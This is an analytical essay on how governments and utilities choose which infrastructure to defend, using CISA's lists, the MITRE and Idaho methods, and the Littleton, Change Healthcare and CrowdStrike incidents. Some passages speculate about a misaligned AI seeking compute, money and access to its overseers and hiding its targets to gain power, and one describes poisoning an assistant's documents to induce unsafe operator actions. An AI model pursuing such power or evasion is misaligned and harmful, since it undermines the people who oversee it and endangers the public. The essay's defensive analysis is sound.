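Obama's order excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services, so the secretary could list a power company but not a commercial software product, even if thousands of power companies ran it. The exclusion left a gap, because one flaw in a widely used product can expose many systems to attack.

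President Biden extended the idea in April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). He told CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose infrastructure could cause nationally significant and cascading harm if it were disrupted or malfunctioned. The list was to guide which companies received federal help and what security requirements they faced. Biden left the method for choosing the entities to the agencies.

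The memorandum's current status is unclear. According to a September 2026 GAO report quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), NSM-22 was under review and the White House had removed it from its public website by August. The administration had not announced a repeal or a replacement, so officials and companies cannot tell from public documents whether the designation still has any effect.

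CISA has proposed a different way to choose which companies must report cyber incidents. Under a draft rule from April 2024, a company in a critical sector would have to report if it exceeded a certain size or met criteria specific to its sector. Companies would work out for themselves whether the rule applied to them. CISA argued that attackers are more likely to target large companies and that attacks on them tend to do more harm.

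A rule like this needs no secret list and covers new companies automatically, but a company's size is only a rough guide to its importance. The rule was still pending in July 2026, nine months after Congress's deadline.

### Listing functions

In 2019, CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, which are services the country depends on, whoever provides them. CISA sorted them into four categories, with nine under "connect", nine under "distribute", 24 under "manage" and 13 under "supply". Examples include distributing electricity, providing medical care and maintaining supply chains.

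CISA defined these as functions whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. The word "corruption" makes this definition broader than the 2001 law's, because it could cover a manufacturer's update server that keeps running but sends out malicious code.

CISA works out what a function depends on by dividing it into sub-functions, then into the systems that carry them out, and finally into the assets that support those systems. GAO gives the example of "supply water", which breaks down into public water systems and then into assets such as treatment plants. The table below shows what a fuller breakdown might look like, using simplified steps that are not CISA's official sub-functions.

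| Sub-function | Systems and assets | Who owns or supplies them |
|---|---|---|
| Collect raw water | Reservoirs, wells, intake pumps | Local governments, water companies, dam operators |
| Treat it | Treatment plants, chemical stores, control systems | Water utilities, chemical manufacturers, control-system vendors |
| Test it | Sensors, laboratories | Water utilities, private laboratories |
| Store and deliver it | Tanks, pumping stations, mains | Water utilities, electricity companies that power the pumps |

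Several organisations in the last column are outside the water sector. An official who listed only water companies would miss the chemical manufacturer and the electricity supplier. The water officials noticed this kind of omission in 2017, and starting from the function makes it easier to spot.

By October 2021, CISA had divided all 55 functions into sub-functions. This work showed that some functions fit poorly into the sectors. All 16 sectors protect sensitive information, and 14 manage hazardous materials. Providing medical care draws on the health sector and ten others, and on companies that few patients have heard of, such as Change Healthcare, a payments processor that hackers disabled in 2024.

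CISA had already used the framework during the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, which disrupted fuel deliveries across much of the south-eastern United States. Its analysts traced the effects through functions such as storing fuel, moving materials by pipeline and maintaining supply chains. They noted that the Plantation Pipeline ran alongside part of Colonial's route but was already at or near capacity. It could therefore carry little more fuel, which shows that an asset remains critical unless the alternative has enough spare capacity.

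A system's spare capacity can vary from day to day. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats because the whole distribution system might otherwise have collapsed, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. On a mild day, the same station might have mattered much less. A list that officials update once a year cannot easily reflect such changes.

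CISA did not rank the functions in the framework, which seriously limits its use as a guide to selective defence. Advisers in one region told GAO that the lack of ranking made all 55 functions equally critical, so they were unsure which to put first. Five of the six regional cybersecurity advisers either did not use the framework or did not understand how it would affect the organisations they helped. CISA answered that it had designed the framework to analyse national risks and that local staff were the least likely to know it.

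CISA's reply is reasonable up to a point, but guards, budgets and software updates have to be assigned to particular places. Someone eventually has to turn each function back into a list of companies and assets, and that list can have all the familiar problems. GAO's one open recommendation is that CISA document its goals for this framework and its strategy for meeting them. In July 2025, CISA was still checking whether the framework was consistent with an executive order that President Trump had signed that March to give states and localities more responsibility.

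### CISA's 100 companies

In November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, described a new attempt to pick a small number of companies. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported how the agency chose them:

1. An intergovernmental Homeland Defense Working Group identified companies that provide the functions most important to the economy, public health and safety, national security and the infrastructure that the armed forces rely on.
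2. CISA compared those companies with five to six years of intelligence about what cyber adversaries seemed to value. The evidence included where they were gaining access in advance, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has done, and where their research and development money was going.
3. Companies that appeared on both lists, about 100 of them, became the first that CISA approached, together with the lead agencies for their sectors.

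The talks cover how each company could isolate its vital systems during an attack and how it would recover. They are about investment and planning, and Andersen expects them to vary widely between companies.

He also acknowledged that 100 was only a start. If CISA decides that a port is especially important, it also needs to talk to the port's electricity supplier, its telecommunications provider and others. If each of the 100 had five such suppliers and none were shared, the list would grow to 600. Where companies share suppliers, the total is smaller, but each shared supplier matters more.

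CISA's other recent plans also address dependencies of this kind. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, reported in October that the agency would develop guidance on third-party dependencies under the plan, which mentioned AI only briefly. Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, reported that an internal memo of 2 November made risky interdependencies a focus for fiscal year 2027.

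This method fixes an important fault in the older lists, which considered only the consequences of losing an asset. A dam could qualify for Level 1 even if no adversary had ever shown interest in it. Evidence about attackers helps CISA direct its limited staff to companies where harm is both serious and more likely. In fiscal year 2020, the agency carried out only 12 of its most thorough regional assessments, which usually take a year. At that rate, it would need 117 years to assess each of the 1,404 listed assets individually. About 100 companies is a far more realistic workload, especially after many employees left CISA in 2025.

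#### Why an AI might want different things

Five years of intelligence about human adversaries helps predict what they will do next, but it may be a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would do. A government that breaks into a port's network may want to delay another country's troops in a war. An AI trying to gain power might care more about computing capacity, money or access to the people who could shut it down. A company that controls these things might not be on either list.

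The two kinds of attacker would probably share some targets. Telecommunications networks, for example, are useful to almost anyone who wants to spy or to interfere with a response. An AI that had learned from accounts of human hacking might also choose some of the same targets as human hackers. But nobody has a comparable record of what misaligned AIs seek when they have a real chance of gaining power.

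Requiring a company to appear on both lists makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI would need ten companies, of which eight are on the list of important companies and five are on the list of adversaries' targets. Between three and five of the ten will be on both. Including every company on either list would cover at least eight, but the combined list would be much longer. CISA's choice makes sense when the aim is to use a small staff well against known enemies, but it could fail if the aim were to close every route to decisive power, because it would leave out at least half of the necessary companies in this example.

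Intelligence also covers only activity that someone noticed. If an adversary hides well in one industry and badly in another, the second will look more heavily targeted. A highly capable AI might leave the least evidence about the targets it valued most.

### The European Union and Australia

In Europe, designation has firmer legal consequences. Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, each member state had until 17 July 2026 to name its critical entities in 11 sectors, which include energy, transport, health, drinking water, food and space. An entity qualifies if it meets three conditions:

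- It provides at least one essential service.
- It operates in the country and has its critical infrastructure there.
- An incident would significantly disrupt that service, or other essential services that depend on it.

To judge how disruptive an incident would be, EU governments must consider the number of users, the entity's market share, the area affected, how far other sectors rely on the service and whether anyone else could provide it. Because it considers alternatives, the EU's test is closer to a search for chokepoints than the American definition is, although it still concerns the loss of a service and not how an attacker could gain power.

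Each government must notify an entity within a month of naming it. The entity then has nine months to assess its risks, and must take protective measures starting ten months after notification. For an entity named on the last permitted day, that duty could start as late as June 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the law has made these organisations harder to disrupt. The directive largely exempts banks, financial market operators and digital infrastructure companies because other EU laws cover them.

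Member states must review their lists at least every four years and tell the European Commission how many entities they have named in each sector. They do not have to publish the names. An entity that provides the same or similar essential services in six or more member states can receive extra scrutiny as one "of particular European significance".

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as later amended, covers 22 classes of asset in 11 sectors. The home affairs minister can privately declare some of these assets "systems of national significance". The minister must consider how a serious incident would affect the country's stability, defence and security, and how the asset and other critical assets depend on one another.

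By 2023, Australia had declared more than 160 such systems. The government can require their operators to prepare cyber incident response plans, hold exercises, look for vulnerabilities and report on how their systems are running. This is much closer to selective defence than a sector list is, because these duties apply only to a small group of assets. Australia generally forbids people to reveal which assets are in that group.

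### Growth, delay, politics and secrecy

Critics argue that national lists grow too long, become outdated, reflect political pressure and help attackers choose targets. The growth of the National Asset Database supports the first complaint. Officials have little reason to leave an asset off, because they may be blamed if it is attacked but face almost no consequences for including it needlessly. But the later prioritisation programme shows that strict thresholds can stop this growth.

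Delay is harder to fix. Stakeholders told GAO that cyberattacks were one of their main concerns, but the list still reflected older threats and included some facilities that had already closed. Regular revision helps with changes that take years, but it helps much less if attackers' abilities change within months, because the EU allows up to four years between reviews and the American programme works on an annual cycle.

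Politics can affect which assets get on a list. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has used the number of prioritised assets in each state as one factor in awarding security grants. CISA officials said this encouraged states to nominate borderline cases. The effect on grants was probably modest, because the count made up only about 10% of the formula and the law guaranteed each state a minimum. FEMA officials said the counts were not strongly correlated with states' risk scores.

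Political decisions have more clearly affected what happens after a site is listed. CISA used to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical facilities. In 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, but a senator's objection stopped the Senate from considering the bill, and CISA's authority lapsed that July. Inspectors could still offer advice, but the facilities no longer had to follow it.

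Listing functions partly addresses the problems of both growth and delay, because a country's need for clean water changes more slowly than the equipment that supplies it. The list can stay short while analysts update the record of which systems support each function. But the list is based on what society needs, which may differ from what an attacker needs. For example, a modest data centre that could help an escaped AI survive might not support any important national function.

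Governments that worry a list of critical functions and companies could help attackers usually keep it secret, but this also makes the list less useful to defenders. A water company cannot give priority to a hospital's pipes if it does not know that the hospital is on a classified list. Openness has risks too, and in 2025 DHS closed a public service of maps and other infrastructure data that some local planners and researchers had used to prepare for emergencies.

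Secrecy protects an asset less when attackers already know about it. It may do little for CISA's 100 companies, because each was listed partly on evidence that adversaries are interested in it. A list of assets that no attacker had yet thought of, or of what an AI would need to gain power, would be much more sensitive. Such a list would be difficult to keep from an AI if the agencies and companies involved used that AI to plan their defences.

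## Crown-jewel protection inside an organisation

A company on one of these national lists still has to work out which of its own systems matter most. Its engineers know the equipment, can test what happens when a part fails, and can change the design if the result is unacceptable.

An imaginary water utility serves 10,000 people. It has a few wells, one treatment plant, a storage tank on a hill, and an office where staff handle bills and email. Like many utilities, it adds a little caustic soda to make the water less corrosive to pipes. The usual dose is harmless, but a very large one could injure people.

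### Finding the crown jewels

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, developed the Crown Jewels Analysis method. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) applies it to the computers that run physical equipment. The paper defines a crown jewel as a device that can cause the organisation's mission to fail if it breaks down or doesn't perform as intended. The team doing the analysis starts with the mission and works down through four layers.

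| Layer | At the water utility |
|---|---|
| Mission objectives | Deliver safe drinking water |
| Operational tasks | Treat the water; keep the tank full |
| System functions | Measure the flow; set the chemical dose; check who is logging in |
| Assets | Flow meter; dosing controller; operator's workstation; login server |

Staff then rate how badly the loss of each item would affect the item above it, on a four-level scale: total mission failure, significant degradation, partial loss with a workaround, and little or no loss. Once the map is complete, the team can simulate the failure of an asset and follow the effects upwards. It can also simulate several failures at once, which helps with assets whose loss is dangerous only in combination.

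According to MITRE (2021), the analysis confirms the crown jewels an organisation already knows about and reveals unexpected ones. At the water utility, everyone would name the dosing controller, but fewer would think of the login server. Kertzner and his co-authors warn that often nobody understands all the dependencies, so the team has to interview managers, operators, engineers, technicians and network administrators.

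The effect of losing an asset also depends on how it fails. If the dosing controller stops, an operator can work around the loss by adding the chemical by hand. If the controller keeps running and adds 20 times too much, the mission fails completely. MITRE's definition covers both cases, but the worked examples in the 2022 paper deal with devices that stop working. A team that copied them too closely could rate the utility's most dangerous device as a minor one.

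### Working backwards from the worst outcome

Crown Jewels Analysis identifies what to protect first, but it doesn't trace how an attacker would get there. Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, designed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) to cover both. In *CCE Phase 1* (2020), Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel tell the team to assume that the attacker is already inside, with every password, a good understanding of the equipment and plenty of resources. The method then has four phases:

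1. Consequence prioritisation: the team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work, removes those that nobody could cause through computers, and scores the rest by severity.
2. System-of-systems analysis: the team gathers manuals, diagrams, access lists and details of contractors for the systems behind the worst events. It needs a plan to protect this file, which would be very useful to an attacker.
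3. Consequence-based targeting: the team plans the attack as an adversary would, including the access it needs, the actions it takes, their timing and what triggers them.
4. Mitigations and protections: the team looks first for a protection, which makes the outcome impossible to cause by cyber means. If it can't find one, it turns to mitigations, which help people detect an attack, contain it or recover.

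The severity score in the first phase is a weighted sum. In the laboratory's example for electricity companies, each event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on six criteria. The area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack each have a weight of 3. Safety and the owner's confidence in the restored system each have a weight of 2, and cost has a weight of 1, so the maximum score is 70. An accident that wrecked a steam turbine and cost $42 million scored 38, or 54% of the maximum.

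A sum like this can rank the worst events too low. An event that killed several people but scored zero on every other criterion would get 10 points out of 70, or 14%, far below the turbine. Raising the weight on safety to 3, the top of the usual range, would increase its score only to 20%. The laboratory lets each organisation change the criteria and weights, and the water utility would be wise to list any event that could kill people, regardless of its total.

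For the water utility, the worst event is an overdose of caustic soda that reaches people's homes. The second phase shows that a controller runs the dosing pump, that staff can adjust the controller from the operator's workstation, and that they sometimes connect to the workstation from home. It also shows that the pump is much larger than the plant needs.

In the third phase, the team writes out a likely attack. The attacker exploits an unpatched flaw in the office firewall, captures an administrator's login and uses it to take over the workstation. They then set the pump to its maximum rate and make the screen show normal readings.

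This is only one of many possible attacks. Freeman and colleagues compare them to the branches of a tree, which join at choke points on the way down to the trunk. Attack graphs serve a similar purpose, but CCE teams concentrate on the most plausible attacks and don't try to list them all, so they could miss a route. At the water utility, though, every cyberattack that causes an overdose has to make the dosing pump deliver too much chemical for the water passing through. A protection at that last step would also block the routes nobody had thought of.

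### A limit that software cannot override

The laboratory gives the example of a storage tank with a float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high, regardless of the controller's commands. In January 2024, a water system in Muleshoe, Texas, overflowed in an attack linked to Russian hacktivists, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The engineers can limit the caustic soda dose by fitting a smaller pump. Suppose the plant treats 100,000 litres of water an hour and needs 10 milligrams of the chemical per litre, or 1 kilogram an hour. The existing pump can deliver 20 kilograms an hour, enough for 200 milligrams per litre. The engineers decide that anything up to 25 milligrams per litre is safe, so they fit a pump that can deliver at most 1.5 kilograms an hour. At full flow, the highest possible dose is now 15 milligrams per litre.

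But an attacker could slow the water instead of speeding up the pump. At 10,000 litres an hour, even the small pump would produce a dose of 150 milligrams per litre. The engineers add a mechanical flow switch that cuts the pump's power whenever the flow drops below 75,000 litres an hour. The highest dose the pump can sustain is then 1.5 kilograms in 75,000 litres, or 20 milligrams per litre.

An attacker who controlled the firewall, the logins, the workstation and the controller still could not exceed that dose, because neither the pump's size nor the switch depends on software. The separation premise, that the asset stays safe when the systems around it are compromised, is true for this one outcome.

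The attacker could still shut down the wells and leave the town without water, or trick a technician into fitting a larger pump. Each bad outcome needs its own limit, and some don't have an obvious one. The chemical overdose is easy to rule out because the plant never needs a dose that large. But an AI that took over a data centre might only use it to run programs, which is the data centre's normal work. A physical limit that stopped this would also stop the legitimate work.

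### High Value Assets

The US government asks its agencies to make similar choices through the High Value Asset programme, which covers their most critical information and systems. In May 2018, the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to send it an updated, prioritised list of these assets, according to FCW's *DHS issues new directive to protect high-value assets* (2018). That December, White House budget director Mick Mulvaney set out how agencies should govern the programme, designate assets and use data to rank them in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018).

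The department also has to lead in-depth assessments of the most essential assets, which gives agencies an outside check on their defences. But GAO found that it had not resolved problems with completing the required assessments, even though a short list of assets is supposed to make such detailed work possible. GAO recommended a schedule and plan for completing them, and the department agreed.

### How attackers get to guarded systems

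Suppose the water utility sets its dosing controller to accept commands only from the operator's workstation. The controller is harder to attack directly, but an attacker who takes over the workstation can send it the same commands the operator can. Fortune (2026) describes the main ways to reach a controller behind a secure gateway: steal someone's remote-access login, break into the gateway or the private network, or take control of an operator's workstation. An organisation that protects only its controllers leaves all of these routes open.

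The Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon has used such routes extensively. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told Congress that the group had infiltrated transport networks, energy grids and water utilities to lie dormant until the Chinese government wanted to use its access (Montgomery, 2026). China denies involvement. In February 2024, US agencies said that the group had kept access to some victims' office systems for at least five years (The Record, *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*).

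Tenable's *Volt Typhoon* explains that the group typically begins an intrusion by taking over old or badly configured routers in unrelated homes and small offices and relaying its traffic through them. It then enters the victim's network through a flaw in a firewall, web server or remote-access device. Once inside, it uses stolen logins and the administrators' own tools, so its activity can look like normal work.

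The victim cannot secure a stranger's router, and the attacker can easily replace a lost one. In 2024, the US Justice Department confirmed that it had disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon was using. That November, Business of Tech's *Volt Typhoon Resurfaces with Advanced Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reported that the group had compromised 30% of the visible routers in two Cisco models within 37 days. As with small substations, there are too many routers to defend, so the victim has to stop the attacker later in the attack.

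Administrator accounts are a better chokepoint to defend. If one account works on both the office computers and the control systems, an attacker who steals its password can cross any barrier between them. Giving administrators separate accounts and separate computers for the control systems removes that route, but it slows their work, and one forgotten exception can restore it. Outside suppliers with remote access create the same problem.

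AI assistants may give attackers another way to affect a control network. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an electricity company uses an assistant that reads its manuals and maintenance records. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a busy operator carries it out. The attacker never has to connect to the control network, because the operator already has access to it. A physical limit would still work if it covered that action.

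### The intrusion at Littleton

By February 2023, intruders were in the systems of the municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to The Record. The utility supplies water and electricity in a town of about 10,000 residents. It owns no power plants and isn't part of the high-voltage grid, so it would be an odd choice for a national list of critical assets.

The intruders had found a weakness in a firewall. The American Public Power Association, a trade group, reports that a security contractor had not finished installing a patch for it. The utility also didn't regularly update the passwords for key systems, and anyone with an administrator's login could reach the entire network. According to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*, the intruders stole logins and posed as a legitimate employee. Malware might have given them away, but they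 installed none.

The utility learned of the intruders from the FBI, which phoned on a Friday shortly before Thanksgiving 2023 to say that the utility was one of about 200 victims. The general manager, Nick Lawler, thought the call was a scam, partly because the caller asked him to click on a link. Federal agents arrived the following Monday. With Lawler's permission, they watched the intruders for about another month before the utility removed them. The intrusion lasted more than 300 days in total.

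By chance, the utility had begun installing sensors from Dragos, a security company, on its control systems a month or two before the call. Dragos staff found the intruders moving between computers "close to the utility's OT" (operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment). The intruders had used ordinary Windows features for sharing files and controlling another computer remotely.

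Dragos also found that the intruders had taken data. They were looking for operating procedures and the layout of the electricity grid, which would help someone plan an attack. They did not get sensitive customer information, and Boston 25 News reports that the utility's operations were unaffected. CBS News says investigators caught the intruders before they gained control of operations, which could have let them poison the water.

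The sources disagree about why the intruders got no further. MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article credits the barriers between the office and control networks. But the trade association describes a flat network with few internal barriers, and Dragos, which sells products for this problem, lists the mixing of office and control traffic among the utility's difficulties. The networks may have been partly separated, but in a way that a stolen administrator's login could have defeated.

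The intruders may also have had no reason to go further yet. Tim Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, told CBS that the group was trying to gain access and lie dormant in case China needed that access in a crisis. The lack of damage at Littleton is therefore weak evidence that its defences worked. The utility evidently didn't trust those defences, because it rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated the key parts from each other. Lawler said a utility of its size didn't have the staff to do that alone, and CISA's experts helped.

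The Littleton case also weakens the argument that intruders are more likely to be noticed the further they spread. The intruders moved around the network for about nine months, and only a warning from outside exposed them.

### Running without the network

A defender who expects to lose the network can still plan to keep the asset safe. A water utility, for example, can limit the chemical dose, train its operators to run the plant by hand, and, in an emergency, disconnect the control systems from everything else.

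Attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 tested manual operation. PBS reported that they affected at least seven states, and a later count was at least a dozen. A *60 Minutes* post carried by Gondola says hackers reached pumps, valves and water pressure in several cases, and some utilities lost remote control and switched to manual operation. The water remained safe. Investigators were looking into whether Iranian hackers were responsible.

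This is encouraging, but the attackers made it easy to know when to switch. As the commentator aghuff notes, an operator who is locked out of a screen knows within minutes. If an attacker quietly changed the readings on the screen, the operators might not realise they needed to take over. To notice, they would need gauges and water tests that don't depend on the compromised system.

#### CI Fortify

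CISA is now trying to make this kind of preparation routine. It launched its CI Fortify programme on 5 May 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026). Australia had published guidance under the same name the previous October. CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telephone and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their control networks. It wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

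On 28 July, CISA (2026) and its partners added detailed advice on disconnecting. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out six steps. The operator:

1. identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service;
2. identifies critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and decides how much they need;
3. groups systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to threats;
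4. maps every connection to the vital systems;
5. builds points where staff can cut those connections;
6. writes a plan for cutting them and tests it.

The fifth step is usually the hardest, because a control network may depend on the office network in ways that nobody notices until the two are disconnected. They may share a login service, backups, storage or a clock. If the water utility's workstation checks passwords with a server in the office, disconnecting the office could lock out the operator. The utility has to give the control network its own version of each service before disconnecting it. The guidance recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, since testing only some may not reveal every dependency.

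Operators can disconnect systems in stages. In the guidance's example, an electricity company first blocks access for staff working from home, then remote access from its own premises. Next, it cuts all links between its office and control systems, followed by less important links to other companies' control systems. Complete isolation comes last. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

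Those triggers depend on warning. At Littleton, a plan that began at the first sign of an intruder would have started about nine months late. That might still be soon enough to stop an attacker who was saving its access for a war. But disconnecting the plant only stops the attacker from sending new commands. The Idaho laboratory describes malicious code that runs on a set date or when the equipment reaches a certain state, and such code would still work after the plant was isolated. Losing the connection could even trigger it.

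CI Fortify therefore also covers recovery. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, CISA wants operators to keep backups of critical settings and to practise replacing compromised systems and running equipment by hand. Physical limits help during this work because they prevent the worst outcome even if the malicious code is still there.

It's too early to say how much the programme has achieved. Starks reported in November that CISA had included CI Fortify assessments in its talks with some of the roughly 100 companies it chose to approach first. A utility like Littleton's is unlikely to be one of them, though it would probably need the most help. CISA also has fewer people to give that help. Montgomery told Congress in April that, by the agency's own assessment, 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant.

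#### What disconnection costs

When a system is isolated, staff can't fix faults from home, the equipment maker can't log in to help, and neighbouring utilities stop receiving automatic updates. The July guidance warns that isolated systems miss security patches and are harder for outsiders to monitor. Staff also have to carry files in on USB drives and other removable media, which may be infected, and the machines that scan those media may also be out of date. An air gap therefore doesn't fully isolate a system, even from attackers with ordinary human skill.

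Some organisations can't isolate themselves fully. A company with sites spread over hundreds of miles may have to send its control signals through a telephone company's network. The guidance is to treat that network as hostile and encrypt the traffic with separate, dedicated devices. An internet-facing service can't operate offline, so its owner has to strengthen the boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly. Companies that sell computing power over the internet would have the same problem.

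For the water utility, the first limit would probably be staff. Keeping one person at the treatment plant and another at the wells around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. If the utility has only four qualified operators, each would have to work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for several days, but not for months. The utility could borrow operators from neighbouring utilities, unless the same attack had forced them to run their systems by hand as well.

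At 1 kilogram an hour, 720 kilograms of caustic soda would last the utility 30 days. It would then need a delivery, and according to the guidance, operators would be competing for chemicals, fuel and repair crews in a crisis. The utility could make its stocks last longer by supplying less water and giving the hospital priority. If the supplier's ordering system was also down, someone would have to arrange the delivery without it.

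## Shared suppliers and software that many functions depend on

The company that sells the water utility its caustic soda probably supplies many other utilities too. If the company's ordering system fails, they all start to run short at about the same time. A shared dependency is a supplier or piece of software used by so many organisations that its failure stops many functions at once. In 2024, an attack on one company and an accident at another each caused widespread disruption, although few of the people affected had heard of either company.

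### Why lists of operators miss them

Suppose a country has 500 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of an outage that closes it for a week. About five close in an average year, rarely at the same time, and their neighbours can take the patients. Now suppose 200 of the hospitals keep their patient records with the same company and can't stay open without it, and that the company also has a 1% chance of failing each year.

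Each of those 200 hospitals now has about a 2% chance of closing each year, which would alarm few managers. The average number of closures rises only from five a year to seven. But about once a century, all 200 close at the same time, and the other hospitals can't take all their patients.

An official who assesses the hospitals one by one sees 500 modest risks. The records company may look unimportant too, since it has offices and servers but no patients. To find the shared risk, someone has to ask every hospital which companies it relies on and count how often each one appears.

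A shared dependency can also make selective defence very efficient. If the records company cuts its failure rate by 90%, the risk of that mass closure falls by the same proportion, and a regulator has to deal with one company instead of 200 hospitals. But the company is a chokepoint only for some attackers. Someone who wants to close a single hospital can attack it directly, and an AI running many copies of itself might attack all 200 separately, though that would take more work than attacking the company.

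### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is the largest medical claims clearinghouse in the United States. When a patient visits a doctor, a clearinghouse confirms that the patient has insurance, sends the doctor's bill to the insurer and helps get the insurer's payment to the doctor.

Change's share of this business depends on the measure. The Justice Department said in 2022 that about half of Americans' health insurance claims passed through Change each year. The Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury, put the value of the claims it handled at $2 trillion a year, an estimated 44% of the money flowing through the medical system. But the chief executive of Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that Change processed about 6% of all payments. These figures can all be right, because a clearinghouse can pass on a claim without handling the payment. An official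 who looked only at payments could have underestimated how much the medical system depended on Change.

#### The attack

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive said that criminals used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a portal that let staff work remotely. The portal didn't have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The criminals moved through the network, copied data and, nine days later, launched ransomware that encrypted Change's systems.

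UnitedHealth didn't yet know how the attackers had entered, so it immediately cut the connections to Change Healthcare's data centres. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, said this worked and that nobody had found any sign of the attack spreading beyond Change. But disconnecting Change also left its customers without the service. Change had backups, but the Office of Financial Research found that it had not isolated them properly from the network, so the attack affected them too.

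Witty also said that UnitedHealth repelled an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Most attempts are probably crude, but a company that faces so many should expect somebody to get in eventually. A portal that accepts a stolen password makes breaking in much easier.

#### The effects

The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024 about the cyberattack on Change Healthcare. According to AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, 94% said the attack had hurt them financially, and a third said it had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The attack had directly affected patient care at 74% of the hospitals, for example by delaying authorisation of necessary treatment. Doctors with small practices had less money in reserve. In an American Medical Association survey, 55% of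 doctors said they had used personal funds to cover practice expenses.

The stolen data concerned about 192.7 million people, according to the latest figure in the US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. That is more than half the country's population.

Other clearinghouses existed, but hospitals could not easily switch to them. The Office of Financial Research reports that Change had exclusivity clauses in its contracts with more than a third of its clients. Some insurers accepted claims only through Change, so even a hospital that used a competitor couldn't get its bills to those insurers. Change waived the clauses after the attack, but switching was slow and expensive. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again, but at the end of August the company was still restoring some other services.

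#### Whether anyone had listed it

CISA and the health department were drafting a list of "systemically important entities" before the attack, and CISA had expected to finish it in September 2023. Jen Easterly, who then led CISA, said in March 2024 that Change was not on the list, according to KFF Health News' *Cyberattacks Plague the Health Industry. Critics Call Feds' Response Feeble and Fractured* (2024). Her deputy replied that the list was only a draft. Two months after the attack, President Biden formally ordered CISA to identify such entities.

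The Justice Department had recognized Change's importance two years earlier, when it sued unsuccessfully to stop UnitedHealth from buying the company for $13 billion. One of the department's senior lawyers called Change's network "a critical data highway", and a court filing by the department quoted Change as saying that the healthcare system "would not work without Change Healthcare".

The government failed to identify this critical function even though it had the necessary information. Justice Department lawyers had gathered it for an antitrust lawsuit, but it apparently had no effect on the officials choosing what to defend. This kind of failure is easier to fix than most because those officials only needed to read the lawsuit, not predict a new kind of attack.

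The financial industry has had cases similar to Change. The Office of Financial Research points to recent attacks on three of the industry's suppliers, ICBC Financial Services, EquiLend and Ongoing Operations. People learned that each supplier was more important than they had thought only when its service stopped.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends out small updates that specify what the software should look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed computers running Windows.

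The software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). This mismatch caused the software to try to read memory beyond the area it was supposed to use, which crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

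Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Ranking software by the number of computers running it would have put CrowdStrike far down the list. But its customers included many of the enterprises that run critical services, and thousands of travellers had their flights delayed or cancelled. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reported that about 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

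Selective defence can itself create a shared dependency. Organisations that wanted strong protection for important computers bought the same product, and those computers then failed together. One supplier's mistake can therefore stop critical systems at many separate companies.

CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not have exploited this bug. But the accident showed how many important machines the company's update system could reach in little more than an hour. An attacker who gained control of such a system could presumably do worse than crash those machines. CrowdStrike's update system resembles the obscure update server described earlier, but it could also do grave harm by accident.

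A supplier can limit such accidents by updating a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when an update fixes a security flaw, the other 99% stay exposed while the supplier waits for the results.

### How regulators began to list suppliers

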